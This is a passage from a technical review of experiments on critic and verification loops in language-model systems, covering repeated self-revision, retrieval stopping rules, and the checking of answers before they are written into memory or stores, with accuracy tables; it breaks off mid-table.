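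The code experiment resembles retrieval in that both the generator and the critic relied on a false statement in their input. But the researchers planted the statement in the task itself, which models have good reason to accept. A model might be less likely to accept a false statement from a retrieved page, especially if other pages contradict it. A note in the model's own working memory resembles an instruction more closely than a page does, so the model might accept an error there more readily.

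A critic in a RAG system can also look for another document, whereas the medical models had only one image to examine. How much this helps depends on how often a new search contradicts a false answer that the critic would otherwise accept, and none of these studies measured that rate.

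## Experiments that repeat checking and revision over several rounds

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model that reviewed its own answer could miss its mistakes or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Those models are old now, and researchers have since changed the loop. Some trained models to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, some gave the critic tools or new documents, and others studied how to decide when to stop. The same failure still appears when a loop only rereads the same material. Loops that bring in new evidence do better, although much of the apparent correction in these experiments comes from critics preventing damage rather than fixing errors.

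### Wrong answers that the loop keeps

Jin and colleagues found that their medical models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers in a single check. They also ran that check in a loop. After each check, the generator received the verdict with a short explanation and answered again, for up to five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

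Most of this lock-in happened at the first check. Over the remaining turns, the share of initially wrong answers that had been wrongly accepted at least once grew by only 9 to 15 percentage points.

The fall in accuracy shows that the loop did harm. Lock-in alone doesn't show this, because the locked-in answers were wrong before the loop began. Averaged over six models and five datasets, accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 38.6%. Since the loop also corrected a few answers, it must have turned roughly 8% to 15% of the correct ones into wrong ones. In a separate stress test on two of the datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models, with the largest drop, 17.2 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B.

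Jin and colleagues then replaced the ordinary check with MirageCheck, which tests one distinguishing observation in the image. The share of initially wrong answers that the critic accepted at any point fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started, so MirageCheck prevented the ordinary loop's decline, at least over five turns, but produced no net correction. It finished 2.7 points above the ordinary loop, and about half of that advantage came from a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

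The generator is probably why so few errors were corrected. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, only about 8% of the new answers were correct, so even a critic that caught every error would have sent questions back to a model that rarely answered them correctly.

It is less clear how much of the decline the critic caused. MirageCheck rejects more than twice as many correct answers as the ordinary check, so under the revision model it should have done more damage, not less. The wording of the feedback may be part of the explanation. The prompt includes the verdict and an instruction to "provide a corrected answer", apparently even when the verdict was "correct". If so, accepted answers were also at risk of being made worse, and false alarms mattered less than they do in the revision model. A loop with no critic would have helped to settle this, but the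 comparison included only the two kinds of check.

### How far repeated revision can fall

Wu and colleagues measured much steeper declines under conditions designed to cause them. In their stress setting, the model that revises an answer receives a copy of the problem with a number or condition changed, while the critic and the marking scheme use the original. This resembles a retrieval loop in which the generator works from a false note, such as "designer: Edmund Vale", that the critic was not given.

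In one example, the correct answer to a billing problem was 75 dollars, based on a charge for every 10 minutes. The critic, which was given the correct problem, judged each answer eight times and voted for this one four times. The reviser's copy of the problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the reviser produced a careful solution that came to 40 dollars. The critic voted for that answer six times, and the system accepted it.

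Qwen2.5-3B first answered 70.0% of 500 school mathematics problems correctly. Revising every answer once reduced this to 24.6%, and revising five times reduced it to 11.6%. On 55% of the problems, at least one revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 24% of these cases, most of the critic's eight votes favoured the wrong answer.

These results also test the assumption of constant rates. In the first round, revision fixed 32% of the wrong answers and broke 79% of the correct ones. If those rates had stayed constant, accuracy should have levelled off at about 29%. It fell much further, so the rates must have worsened in later rounds. One likely reason is that the reviser kept working from the altered problem, so it was unlikely to recover the original answer after losing it.

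Accuracy fell steadily in six of the eight settings that Wu and colleagues examined. Four of the six were stress settings with altered problems, so the count is weak evidence of how often accuracy falls in ordinary loops. In one of the other two settings, which involved several rounds of tool use, accuracy stayed flat because revision rarely changed whether an answer was right. In the other, an ordinary loop with no planted errors, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.5% over five rounds.

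In another experiment, the researchers cut the first drafts off at 256 tokens, which left many solutions unfinished, and accuracy was only 45%. Two rounds of revision completed the solutions and raised accuracy to 87%. From the third round on, the reviser received altered problems, and by the sixth round accuracy was 12%. When the model instead wrote new answers from scratch with the same token limit, accuracy stayed between 47% and 85%. This shows that rewriting the same answer can carry errors into later rounds. It doesn't show that ordinary loops peak after two rounds, because the researchers chose when to start altering the problems.

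### A rule for when to stop revising

Wu and colleagues used these loops to test their stopping rule, which allows revision only while the expected gain is positive. The system uses the critic's eight votes to estimate how likely the current answer is to be correct. It can estimate the critic's error rates without labelled examples, but estimating how often revision fixes or breaks an answer requires up to 300 pairs of answers, from before and after revision, labelled right or wrong.

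In the stress setting with Qwen2.5-3B, the rule reached 72.2% accuracy with an average of 0.72 revisions per problem, 60.6 points higher than five forced revisions. But the model had scored 70.0% before any revision, so 58.4 of those points came from not making correct answers wrong. Only the other 2.2 points could be a gain from correction, and their 95% interval includes zero (−0.4 to 4.8).

The table shows accuracy in percent for seven settings. The last column gives results for a fallback method, described below, that keeps the old answer unless the new one receives many more votes.

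| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary loop | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
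| Single tool calls | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

In the first row, revision corrected errors and rarely broke correct answers, and the rule gained 10.5 points over the original answers. Revising every answer five times gained 13.5 points, so the rule lost some of the benefit by stopping too soon. In five of the seven settings, never revising would have done at least as well as the rule. For Qwen2.5-7B under stress, the rule learned to make no revisions.

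The rule failed badly with Llama 3 8B, whose votes as its own critic carried almost no information. It accepted about 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones (a discrimination of 0.03). The estimation method looks for two groups of answers with different acceptance rates. Here the rates were almost identical, and the method estimated that the critic rejected only 8% of correct answers, when the true figure was 61%. The system therefore treated correct answers with several rejections as almost certainly wrong and sent them for revision. Revision made correct answers wrong 94% of the time, and accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 22.3%.

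The estimated false-alarm rate was 27% with 120 problems and further from the true rate with 300, so more data didn't help. A system builder who saw the estimate stabilize as data accumulated could easily mistake that for a good sign.

Low discrimination doesn't always lead to failure, though. The critic for single tool calls had a discrimination of only 0.07, yet the rule scored about the same as a version that knew the true error rates. Revision was harmful enough in that setting that even a poor estimate usually led to the right decision. In simulations, the rule made the wrong choice 18.3% of the time when discrimination was low and the gain or loss from revising was small, and 1.4% of the time when either was large.

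A strong critic was not enough to make revision safe either. In another test on the school problems, Wu and colleagues used a critic trained to score mathematical reasoning, with a discrimination of 0.805. Five forced revisions reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%, as expected, because forced revision ignores the critic's verdicts. But accuracy also fell under the stopping rule, to 66.3%, even when the rule was given the true rates.

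The rule also accounts for only the next revision and uses rates measured in the first round, so it could not predict that revision would suddenly become harmful in the experiment where accuracy peaked after two rounds. Its accuracy there was 69.3%, compared with 86.7% for stopping every problem at round two, a choice made in hindsight.

### Keeping the old answer unless the new one clearly wins

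The system uses the fallback when its probability estimates are unreliable. To check this, the critic is tested on a set of answers already marked right or wrong. If it accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, the system stops estimating probabilities. It then keeps its best answer so far and replaces it only if a revised answer receives at least five more of the eight votes.

Under this condition, an answer with four or more votes can never lose its place, because a rival would need at least nine. In the billing example, the fallback would have kept the correct answer of 75 dollars, because six votes are not enough to displace four.

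With Llama 3 8B, the fallback scored 79.3%, 57 points more than the stopping rule but a point less than making no revisions. Choosing the answer with the most votes, without requiring the five-vote margin, scored 45 points lower than the fallback. Across the seven settings, the fallback never scored more than 2 points below making no revisions. It also gained 7 points in the ordinary loop and 4.2 in the stress setting with Qwen2.5-3B, where it beat the more elaborate rule.

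These results suggest that a sensible default for a loop with an untested critic is to keep the existing answer unless a revision is shown to be better. The system will miss some corrections this way. The default also protects only against bad revisions, so if the first answer and every revision wrongly name Edmund Vale, the system will still return Vale.

None of these experiments involved retrieval. Apart from the planted changes, the critic and the reviser worked on the same problem in every round. In a RAG loop, a rejection can trigger another search, which gives the generator new information.

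### Judging whether the evidence is enough

SIM-RAG is a system built around that kind of rejection. Yang, Rao and Zeng (2025), in *Knowing You Don't Know*, trained a small critic to decide after each round whether to accept the current answer or search again. The loop works as follows:

1. The generator gives its best answer and a short explanation, at first without any documents.
2. The critic reads the question, the documents found so far, the answer and the explanation. It outputs "accept" or "reject".
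3. After a rejection, the system discards the answer. The generator writes a new query, and the system adds the query and its results to the material for the next attempt.
4. The loop ends when the critic accepts an answer or the system reaches its limit on searches.

In the bridge example, discarding the answer after a rejection would remove "Edmund Vale" from the record as a conclusion. But the old query would remain, and it could still influence the next attempt if it contained Vale's name.

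To train the critic, Yang and colleagues ran the system on questions with known answers. The system answered after every round, and the researchers labelled each answer "accept" if it matched the reference and "reject" if it didn't, so no one had to mark which documents were needed. The critic also trains on its own generator's mistakes, which avoids one problem with critics trained on other models' errors. But the labels record whether the answer was right, not whether the evidence was sufficient, so a lucky guess with no support is labelled "accept".

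The critics were versions of Flan-T5 with 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Generator and method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one search | 58.9 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, generator decides when to stop (IRCoT) | 56.4 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, smaller critic | 69.2 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
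| Llama 3 8B, larger critic | 70.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4, one search | 60.3 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, smaller critic | 77.3 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4, larger critic | 77.5 | 39.8 | 46.1 |

Comparisons with a single search overstate the critic's contribution, because SIM-RAG also gets more searches and more attempts. IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching, is a fairer baseline. SIM-RAG with the smaller critic did slightly worse than IRCoT on HotpotQA but clearly better on the other two datasets. A more direct test would run the same loop for a fixed number of rounds without the critic.

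Most TriviaQA questions need only one fact, so the large gain there probably has little to do with long searches. GPT-4 got about 60% right whether it answered from memory or after one search. The critic could accept the answer from memory when it looked right and search only when it didn't, which would help if the two methods failed on different questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the critic of its own answers. It did well on TriviaQA but was clearly worse than the smaller T5 critic on the two datasets whose questions need several facts. They suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers. Training the critic on relevant errors seems to have mattered more than its general ability.

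Accuracy on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions rose as the limit on searches increased from zero to six. At six it was about 30%, compared with 20% when the generator answered once from memory. It showed no sign of the decline that Jin and colleagues found, although six searches may be too few to reveal one. With a perfect critic that could see the reference answers, the same loop would have reached 47.2%. The small critic therefore gained about 10 of a possible 27 points, and lost the rest by accepting wrong answers too early or rejecting right ones.

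The published figures don't show which of these was more common. On HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues give 63.9% for correctly rejecting wrong answers and 13.6% for correctly accepting right ones. These are probably shares of all answers, because as rates within each group they would mean that the critic rejected 86% of right answers but only 64% of wrong ones. If they are shares of all answers, the critic's verdict was right about 78% of the time, but it remains unknown what fraction of wrong answers it caught and what fraction of right answers it rejected.

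### Estimating the value of another search

Further searching can add only confusion even when the current answer is wrong, and one more document can improve an answer that is already acceptable. *Return or Revise?* had already found that predicting the effect of a revision works somewhat better than predicting whether the current answer is correct. Park, Cho and Lee (2025) applied a similar idea to searching in *Stop-RAG*. Their controller estimates how good the answer would be if the system stopped now and how good it could become if it continued.

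To obtain training data, they ran every question through ten rounds of searching without stopping. At each point, the generator wrote eight answers from the documents found so far, and the average word overlap with the reference became the score for stopping there. If *R*(*t*) is the score after round *t*, then the value of stopping is *R*(*t*) and the value of continuing is, at first, the best score that comes later:

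value of continuing at *t* = max{*R*(*t*+1), *R*(*t*+2), …, *R*(10)}

Suppose the scores over four rounds are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. After round one, the system should search again because continuing can raise the score from 0.2 to 0.6. After round two, it should stop because the best later score is 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 it already has.

This target is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the system will later stop at the best moment, and some high scores are luck. During training, Park and colleagues gradually blend in the controller's own estimates for nearby rounds, which vary less. They also use separate questions to set how far the value of stopping must exceed the value of continuing before the system stops.

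The controller is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier much smaller than the generator. Its input includes the original question and the retrieved documents but not the generator's queries or intermediate answers. A false intermediate answer therefore can't affect the controller directly, although that answer may have determined which documents were retrieved.

Park and colleagues compared the controller with always running ten rounds and with asking the generator when to stop. The figures are the percentage of exact matches on 1,000 test questions from each set.

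| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own system, ten rounds | 34.5 | 51.0 | 64.9 |
| Own system, generator decides | 34.2 | 51.4 | 64.9 |
| Own system, Stop-RAG | 36.8 | 52.4 | 68.2 |
| CoRAG, ten rounds | 30.9 | 55.0 | 65.3 |
| CoRAG, generator decides | 31.1 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| CoRAG, Stop-RAG | 31.5 | 54.7 | 65.7 |

This comparison isolates the controller's effect much better than the SIM-RAG results do, because the baseline runs the same searches without a stopping decision. The controller improves on ten rounds by leaving out later material, not by correcting anything. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it stopped after 5.1 rounds on average. The system found fewer of the needed documents than it did in ten rounds (82.6% instead of 88.3%), but it answered more questions correctly because it also collected far fewer irrelevant documents.

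Stopping early is not enough by itself. When the generator decided when to stop, it averaged 5.0 rounds on the same set, almost the same average, but did no better than with ten rounds. It had found only 79.1% of the needed documents, which suggests that it stopped early on the wrong questions.

With CoRAG, whose generator was specially trained for multi-round retrieval, the gains were at most 0.6 points, and the score on HotpotQA fell by 0.3. Differences this small could be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that CoRAG's generator had already learned to ignore distracting documents, so the controller had less harm to prevent.

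The training target also made a clear difference. A controller trained only on yes-or-no labels for whether stopping was better scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, worse than always running all ten rounds with no stopping critic. These labels don't distinguish small advantages from large ones.

### Letting approved documents guide the next search

A critic can also influence what the loop searches for next. *RVR* (Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026), short for Retrieve-Verify-Retrieve, handles questions with many correct answers, such as a request for every film by a certain director. A first search returns 100 passages, and a language model marks each one as relevant or not. The system then adds the text of a few approved passages to the original question to form its next query. Qian and colleagues trained the second retriever to find relevant passages that are missing from its input, so it looks for new answers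 instead of more evidence for the old ones.

The experiment tested two rounds on QAMPARI, whose questions have about 14 answers on average. It measured the share of questions for which the final 100 passages contained every answer.

| Retriever | One search | Two rounds, same retriever | Two rounds, specially trained second retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 28.6% | 28.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 26.9% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
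| INF-Retriever | 29.3% | 31.1% | 33.7% |

The middle column shows the combined gain from the critic and an extra search, which ranges from almost nothing to 3.4 points. Training the second retriever for its new task adds another 1.1 to 2.8 points. The system also did better than two search agents that write their own follow-up queries; the better agent reached 27.0%. The system took 5 to 9 seconds per question, mostly for retrieval. The critic has 30 billion parameters but needed only about one second to judge 100 passages.

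The design limits how generated text can mislead the search, because the next query contains the original question and real passages, with no conclusion written by the model. The critic's mistakes can still do harm. If it wrongly approved the page about "Edmund Vale's bridge", the page's text would influence the second search. If it rejected a good passage, that passage would drop out of the results unless the last search found it again. These errors matter, since Qian and colleagues report that a perfect critic would improve the results considerably. However, they measure whether the passages contain the answers, not whether a generator would use them correctly.

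### Scoring steps before the system is deployed

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses its critic only during training, to teach a generator to avoid bad intermediate steps, including those that happen to lead to a correct answer. A 32-billion-parameter model judged each step in 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions, checking both the reasoning and whether the retrieved documents supported it. It marked 36% of the steps as bad. An 8-billion-parameter critic then learned to write a short reason and give the same kind of verdict.

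The training data kept attempts that continued after a bad step, because a later search can correct the error. A critic that rated everything after the first error as worthless would have given a misleading training signal about retrieval.

Next, the generator explored continuations of each attempt, up to three at a time. Each step's score combined the quality of the final answers it led to with 0.3 times the critic's verdict (1 for sound, 0 for flawed). The generator then learned from pairs of alternative steps to prefer the one with the higher score. For the bridge question, it might learn to prefer a search for who drew up the plans over a search for Vale's university. At answer time it works without a critic, so checking adds no delay.

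The trained generator averaged 34.5% exact matches across five question sets. The fairest baseline, the same procedure without the critic's verdicts, reached 32.7%. Search-R1, a system that learns only from final answers, scored 32.0%. The critic therefore added about 1.8 points, and even this gain is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight on the verdict from 0.3 to 0.5, the score fell to 31.4%, below the version without a critic, but at a weight of 1.0 it was 33.4%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be almost as large as the gain.

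There is better evidence that the critic changed how the generator reached its answers. The share of correct answers with at least one flawed step before them was 40.3% without the verdicts and 26.8% with them. The model that judged these steps had also labelled the critic's training data, which probably favours PRO-Step, but the difference is large.

Kim and colleagues also looked at questions where the first search missed the needed passage but a later search found it. On these questions, PRO-Step answered correctly more often than Search-R1 in all five datasets, with scores of 52.8% and 47.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This accuracy roughly measures the ability to recover from early mistakes, which matters so much in the mathematical models. But each system had its own set of recovered questions, and the two systems differ in more than the critic, so the comparison can't show that step-by-step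 verdicts caused the improvement.

**Choosing among many attempts.** Kim and colleagues used critics to pick the best of up to 128 complete attempts, and the results depended on the critic's subject matter. Two existing critics, one built for mathematics and one for several subjects, chose worse answers as the number of attempts grew, and often did worse than a simple majority vote. More attempts mean more chances for a wrong one to look convincing. The critic trained on retrieval didn't get worse with more attempts. It matched a majority vote on two question sets and beat it on HotpotQA.

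**Learning from regenerated answers.** Kim and colleagues also tried to use the critic's written comments to produce better training examples. They took 1,456 questions that the generator had failed, put the comments into the prompt, and had the original model continue from the last sound step. They then filtered the new attempts by the quality of their final answers and added those that passed to the training data.

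During training, the generator's rate of picking the preferred step rose from 81% to 91%, and its training loss fell by about half. But its average accuracy on test questions fell from 34.5% to 23.8%, and accuracy fell on every test set. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the style of the regenerated steps, which often discussed the critic's comments. The generator learned to write as if it had received feedback, but it had none when it answered real questions. Their filter couldn't detect the problem because it compared only the final answers.

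## Experiments in which accepted outputs are stored or used for training

A single false acceptance can do more harm when the system stores the answer or trains on it. If the system stores the false claim that Edmund Vale designed the Kestrel Bridge, the claim could appear in later answers about Vale's career, bridges of the period or engineers from Leeds. Training on it could affect answers to questions that look nothing like the original. Stored lessons about how to do a task carry the same risk. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table, then edits the wrong row whenever a later table has a different sort order.

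A stored error doesn't necessarily grow. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one error in each of 144 constructed conversations. They prepared a correct and a false version of the same reply, then fed the false one to the memory, the process that wrote the user's next question, both or neither. The error's influence generally faded over the following turns, but it lasted longer when the error had entered through memory. Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, restoring the questions removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. Some errors stayed in memory after they had disappeared from the replies, so a critic that reads only replies would miss them. Each conversation had only one planted error, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when new errors keep arriving.

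### Storing checked answers in the collection

Bidirectional RAG is a system that adds its own answers to the collection it searches. As Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, describes it, an answer must first pass three checks:

- **Entailment.** A small classifier compares each sentence with every retrieved document and keeps the highest probability that a document entails it. The average over all sentences must be at least 0.65.
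- **Citations.** The system calculates what share of the answer's citations point to documents that it really retrieved. The paper states no threshold.
- **Novelty.** The answer must score at least 0.10 for novelty, which is 1 minus its similarity to the closest document in the collection. This keeps out near-duplicates.

Because the first check averages scores across sentences, an answer can pass even if one sentence is invented. If four sentences score 0.85 and an invented fifth scores 0.05, the average is 0.69, and the system would store the whole answer, including the invented sentence.

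Chinthala tested the system on 500 questions from each of four sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Stack Overflow), running each set three times. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | No write-back | Unchecked write-back | Checked write-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20.33% | 70.50% | 40.58% |
| Documents added | 0 | 500 | 140 |
| Citation F1 | 58.26% | 16.75% | 33.03% |
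| Seconds per question | 31.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search finds a document within a set distance of the question. It measures similarity, so a false answer about the Kestrel Bridge raises coverage of later questions about the bridge as much as a true one. Without write-back, coverage was 81.3% on Stack Overflow and zero on the other three sets, so all the coverage that write-back produced on those three came from generated text.

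The unchecked system's coverage may also be inflated. It added 500 documents, but each set had only 400 training questions, which suggests that it also stored answers to the 100 test questions. Some of its matches could therefore be its own earlier answers to the same questions.

Citation F1, which combines the precision and recall of an answer's citations, fell with both checked and unchecked write-back. The checks kept out 72% of the answers but prevented only 39% of the decline. Per stored document, citation quality fell about twice as much with the checks as without them. The first few documents might cause most of the decline, so this doesn't prove that the checks selected badly. A comparison with a filter that stored a random 28% of answers would have shown whether they did.

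The paper never reports the most important number, the collection's hallucination rate, even though it defines this rate and makes a low one a condition of safe growth. It doesn't report the accuracy of the answers either. The experiment therefore shows that checking slows the growth of the collection, but not whether it also slows the growth of error.

### How one stored falsehood can support another

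The entailment check has a deeper problem, according to this reference's own analysis. The system compares a new answer with whatever the search returned, which can include its own earlier answers after write-back.

1. A user asks who designed the Kestrel Bridge. The generator names Vale because of the page about "Edmund Vale's bridge", the critic mistakes the page for support, and the system stores the answer.
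2. Another user asks which well-known structures Leeds graduates designed. The search returns Vale's biography and the stored answer, and the generator writes that Vale, a Leeds graduate, designed the Kestrel Bridge.
3. The stored answer entails this claim, so the critic is right to call it grounded. The citation is valid because the search did return the stored answer, and the wording is new enough to pass the novelty check. The system stores the second answer too.
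4. A third question retrieves both answers, which look like two sources that agree.

The critic made a mistake only in the first step. To handle misleading retrieved evidence, *FVA-RAG* (2025) proposes searching for counter-evidence before the system chooses an answer.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the share of answers that rest on stored output instead of original documents, and *x* the share of stored output that is false. An answer that rests on a false stored item repeats it, which happens with probability *kx*. Any other answer is wrong 10% of the time. The critic catches 70% of unsupported errors and raises false alarms on 10% of supported answers. It sees an inherited error as supported, so it accepts 90% of them, the same share as for correct answers. Among newly accepted answers, the false share is then

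[0.9*kx* + 0.03(1 − *kx*)] / [0.9*kx* + 0.84(1 − *kx*)]

where 0.03 is the chance of a new error that the critic misses and 0.84 is the chance that the critic accepts an answer with no inherited error. The store settles where this equals *x*. The table gives that long-run level for a store that starts empty.

| Share of answers resting on stored output (*k*) | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
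| No critic | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% | 100% |
| Critic checks against everything retrieved | 4% | 7% | 20% | 39% | 100% |
| Critic checks against original documents only | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

When the system relies little on stored output, the ordinary critic removes almost two thirds of the error. At 90% reliance it removes about a quarter, and at 100% it only delays the point at which everything in the store is false. Reliance is likely to rise over time, because the closest match to a new question will often be a stored answer to a similar one.

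In the last row, the same critic cannot see generated text, so it also catches 70% of inherited errors. That change alone keeps the store mostly true at any level of reliance. The figures in this row are optimistic because the critic has already missed every inherited error once. They also depend on the original documents containing the relevant evidence. Still, recording which documents are original seems easier than building a better critic, and Bidirectional RAG's entailment check does not distinguish original documents from generated text.

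### Checking facts before they enter memory

Agents that hold long conversations often store short facts taken from them. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a critic, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to screen such facts before storage. The critic rates the context's support for each proposed fact five times, and the system stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

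In each test, half of the proposed facts were deliberately false, usually because a detail such as a date or someone's home country had been changed. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last two are derived from them.

| Source of facts | False share of stored facts | Correct facts stored | Implied catch rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1% | 58% | 70% | 42% |
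| Shorter conversations (MSC) | 36.7% | 93% | 46% | 7% |
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The synthetic texts were short and unambiguous, and Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper bound. On real conversations, more than a third of the stored facts were false even with the critic. These two tests used only 50 and 41 pairs of true and false facts, so the implied rates are rough.

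Even these results come from a favourable set-up, because the researchers had already put the correct version of each fact into memory, where the critic could consult it. In the circular case above, the memory would contain the false version, and a critic that consulted it would reject the correct one.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined memories that agents had written while working. When the passages cited for a memory didn't support it, a search through more of the earlier history found support about 60% of the time. A critic that reads only the cited passages would therefore reject many valid memories. Roughly a fifth of all memories still had no support after the wider search. In a test on 391 labelled memories, critics were inconsistent in rejecting the unsupported ones.

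### Loose and strict filters on past work

An agent can also store whole attempts at tasks and use them later as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents on long sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic scenes, and one identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. All used GPT-4o-mini and started with 100 or 180 stored examples.

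Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for storing attempts. The first stored nothing new and the second stored every attempt. The third, a loose filter, relied on a language model's judgement, which for the hospital agent was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The fourth, a strict filter, stored only attempts close enough to the known right answer. They call this human evaluation, but they simulated it from the answer key, so it represents a nearly perfect critic that no deployed system would have.

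| Success rate | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Loose filter | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict filter | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The loose filter beat storing everything in all three cases, though the difference on network attacks was too small to be meaningful. Whether it beat storing nothing depended on the task. On hospital records it nearly doubled accuracy, although the numbers of stored and successful attempts imply that at least 58% of the attempts it stored were wrong. Flawed attempts can evidently still be useful examples, perhaps because much of their code is right.

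On driving, the loose filter did 3.5 points worse than storing nothing. It stored almost as many attempts as the strict filter (981 versus 998), so the 14-point gap between the two must come from which attempts they kept. The driving agent's starting examples were real, correct paths, and it retrieved only one example at a time, so a mediocre stored attempt could take the place of a correct path.

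For each policy on the driving task, the researchers also ran a second version in which the agent retrieved the same examples with their outputs corrected. The difference in success between the two versions measures the harm from errors in memory. This harm grew over the run when the agent stored everything. It was smaller with the loose filter but still grew. With the strict filter, which was nearly perfect, it shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent with uncorrected examples was slightly ahead.

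Xiong and colleagues also used the same judges to prune the memory, deleting any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. With the strict judge, this raised success by 1 to 4 points on the three tasks. With the loose judge, success rose slightly on hospital records but fell by 3 points on driving and by 7.6 points on network attacks, to 53.08%. The agent had reached 60.00% on network attacks by storing everything with no critic, so this is one of the clearer cases in which a critic made a loop worse, here by deleting good records.

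### Errors that may return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent stores a faulty rule, acts on it, and records its actions. Later it draws new rules from those records, and one of the new rules contains the old error. A critic that removes the original rule would leave the new one in place.

Their experiments used three text-based environments: household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Three open models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and were tested on 60 to 134 separate tasks after each round. The researchers repeated everything three times. They compared agents that stored raw records of past attempts, rules drawn from those records, or both. Agents of a fourth design stored only the raw records, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed worthwhile, and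 discarded it afterwards.

Agents that discarded their guidance succeeded on 59.9% of test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment. Those that stored raw records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. Even the agents that stored rules did better than a basic agent with no memory, which succeeded on about 41%.

The fourth design also selected how to use its records. A narrower test is more informative because it changed only whether the agent kept or discarded its guidance.

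| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance hurt performance in all four cases, and it hurt Llama much more than Qwen. This doesn't prove that errors in the stored guidance led to new errors, because old guidance could also hurt performance by being irrelevant to the new task.

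To look for whether faulty rules give rise to more faulty rules, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule to the stored rules the agent was using when it produced the records behind the new one. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points. But a correct rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks would also be flagged, and so would its descendants. The researchers also lack the group sizes behind these rates, and they present the result only as consistent with their hypothesis.

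In another test, wrong rules did little immediate harm. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without stored rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. With the wrong rules, it completed about one task fewer than with none. Either the model ignored them or it was already failing the tasks where they would have mattered.

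Filtering the rules had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 judged each new rule before the agent stored it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added rules approved by this strong critic to the design that normally discards its guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. This second comparison has no error margins, and because the added rules stayed fixed, it doesn't test whether old errors lead to new ones.

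### When a critic's bias spreads through memory

A critic that chooses what to store can pass on its own preferences as well as its mistakes. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an agent wrote four answers to each of at most 20 open questions, and an evaluator that favoured longer answers picked one answer per question to store. A second agent, with no such evaluator, then answered new questions with the stored answers in its memory. The study compared this second agent's behaviour with that of an agent whose memory came from an unbiased evaluator.

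| Bias and model | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Length, older DeepSeek model (V4-Chat) | 13.18 |
| Length, same model, memories summarized | 2.03 |
| Length, newer DeepSeek model (V4-Pro) | 0.00 |
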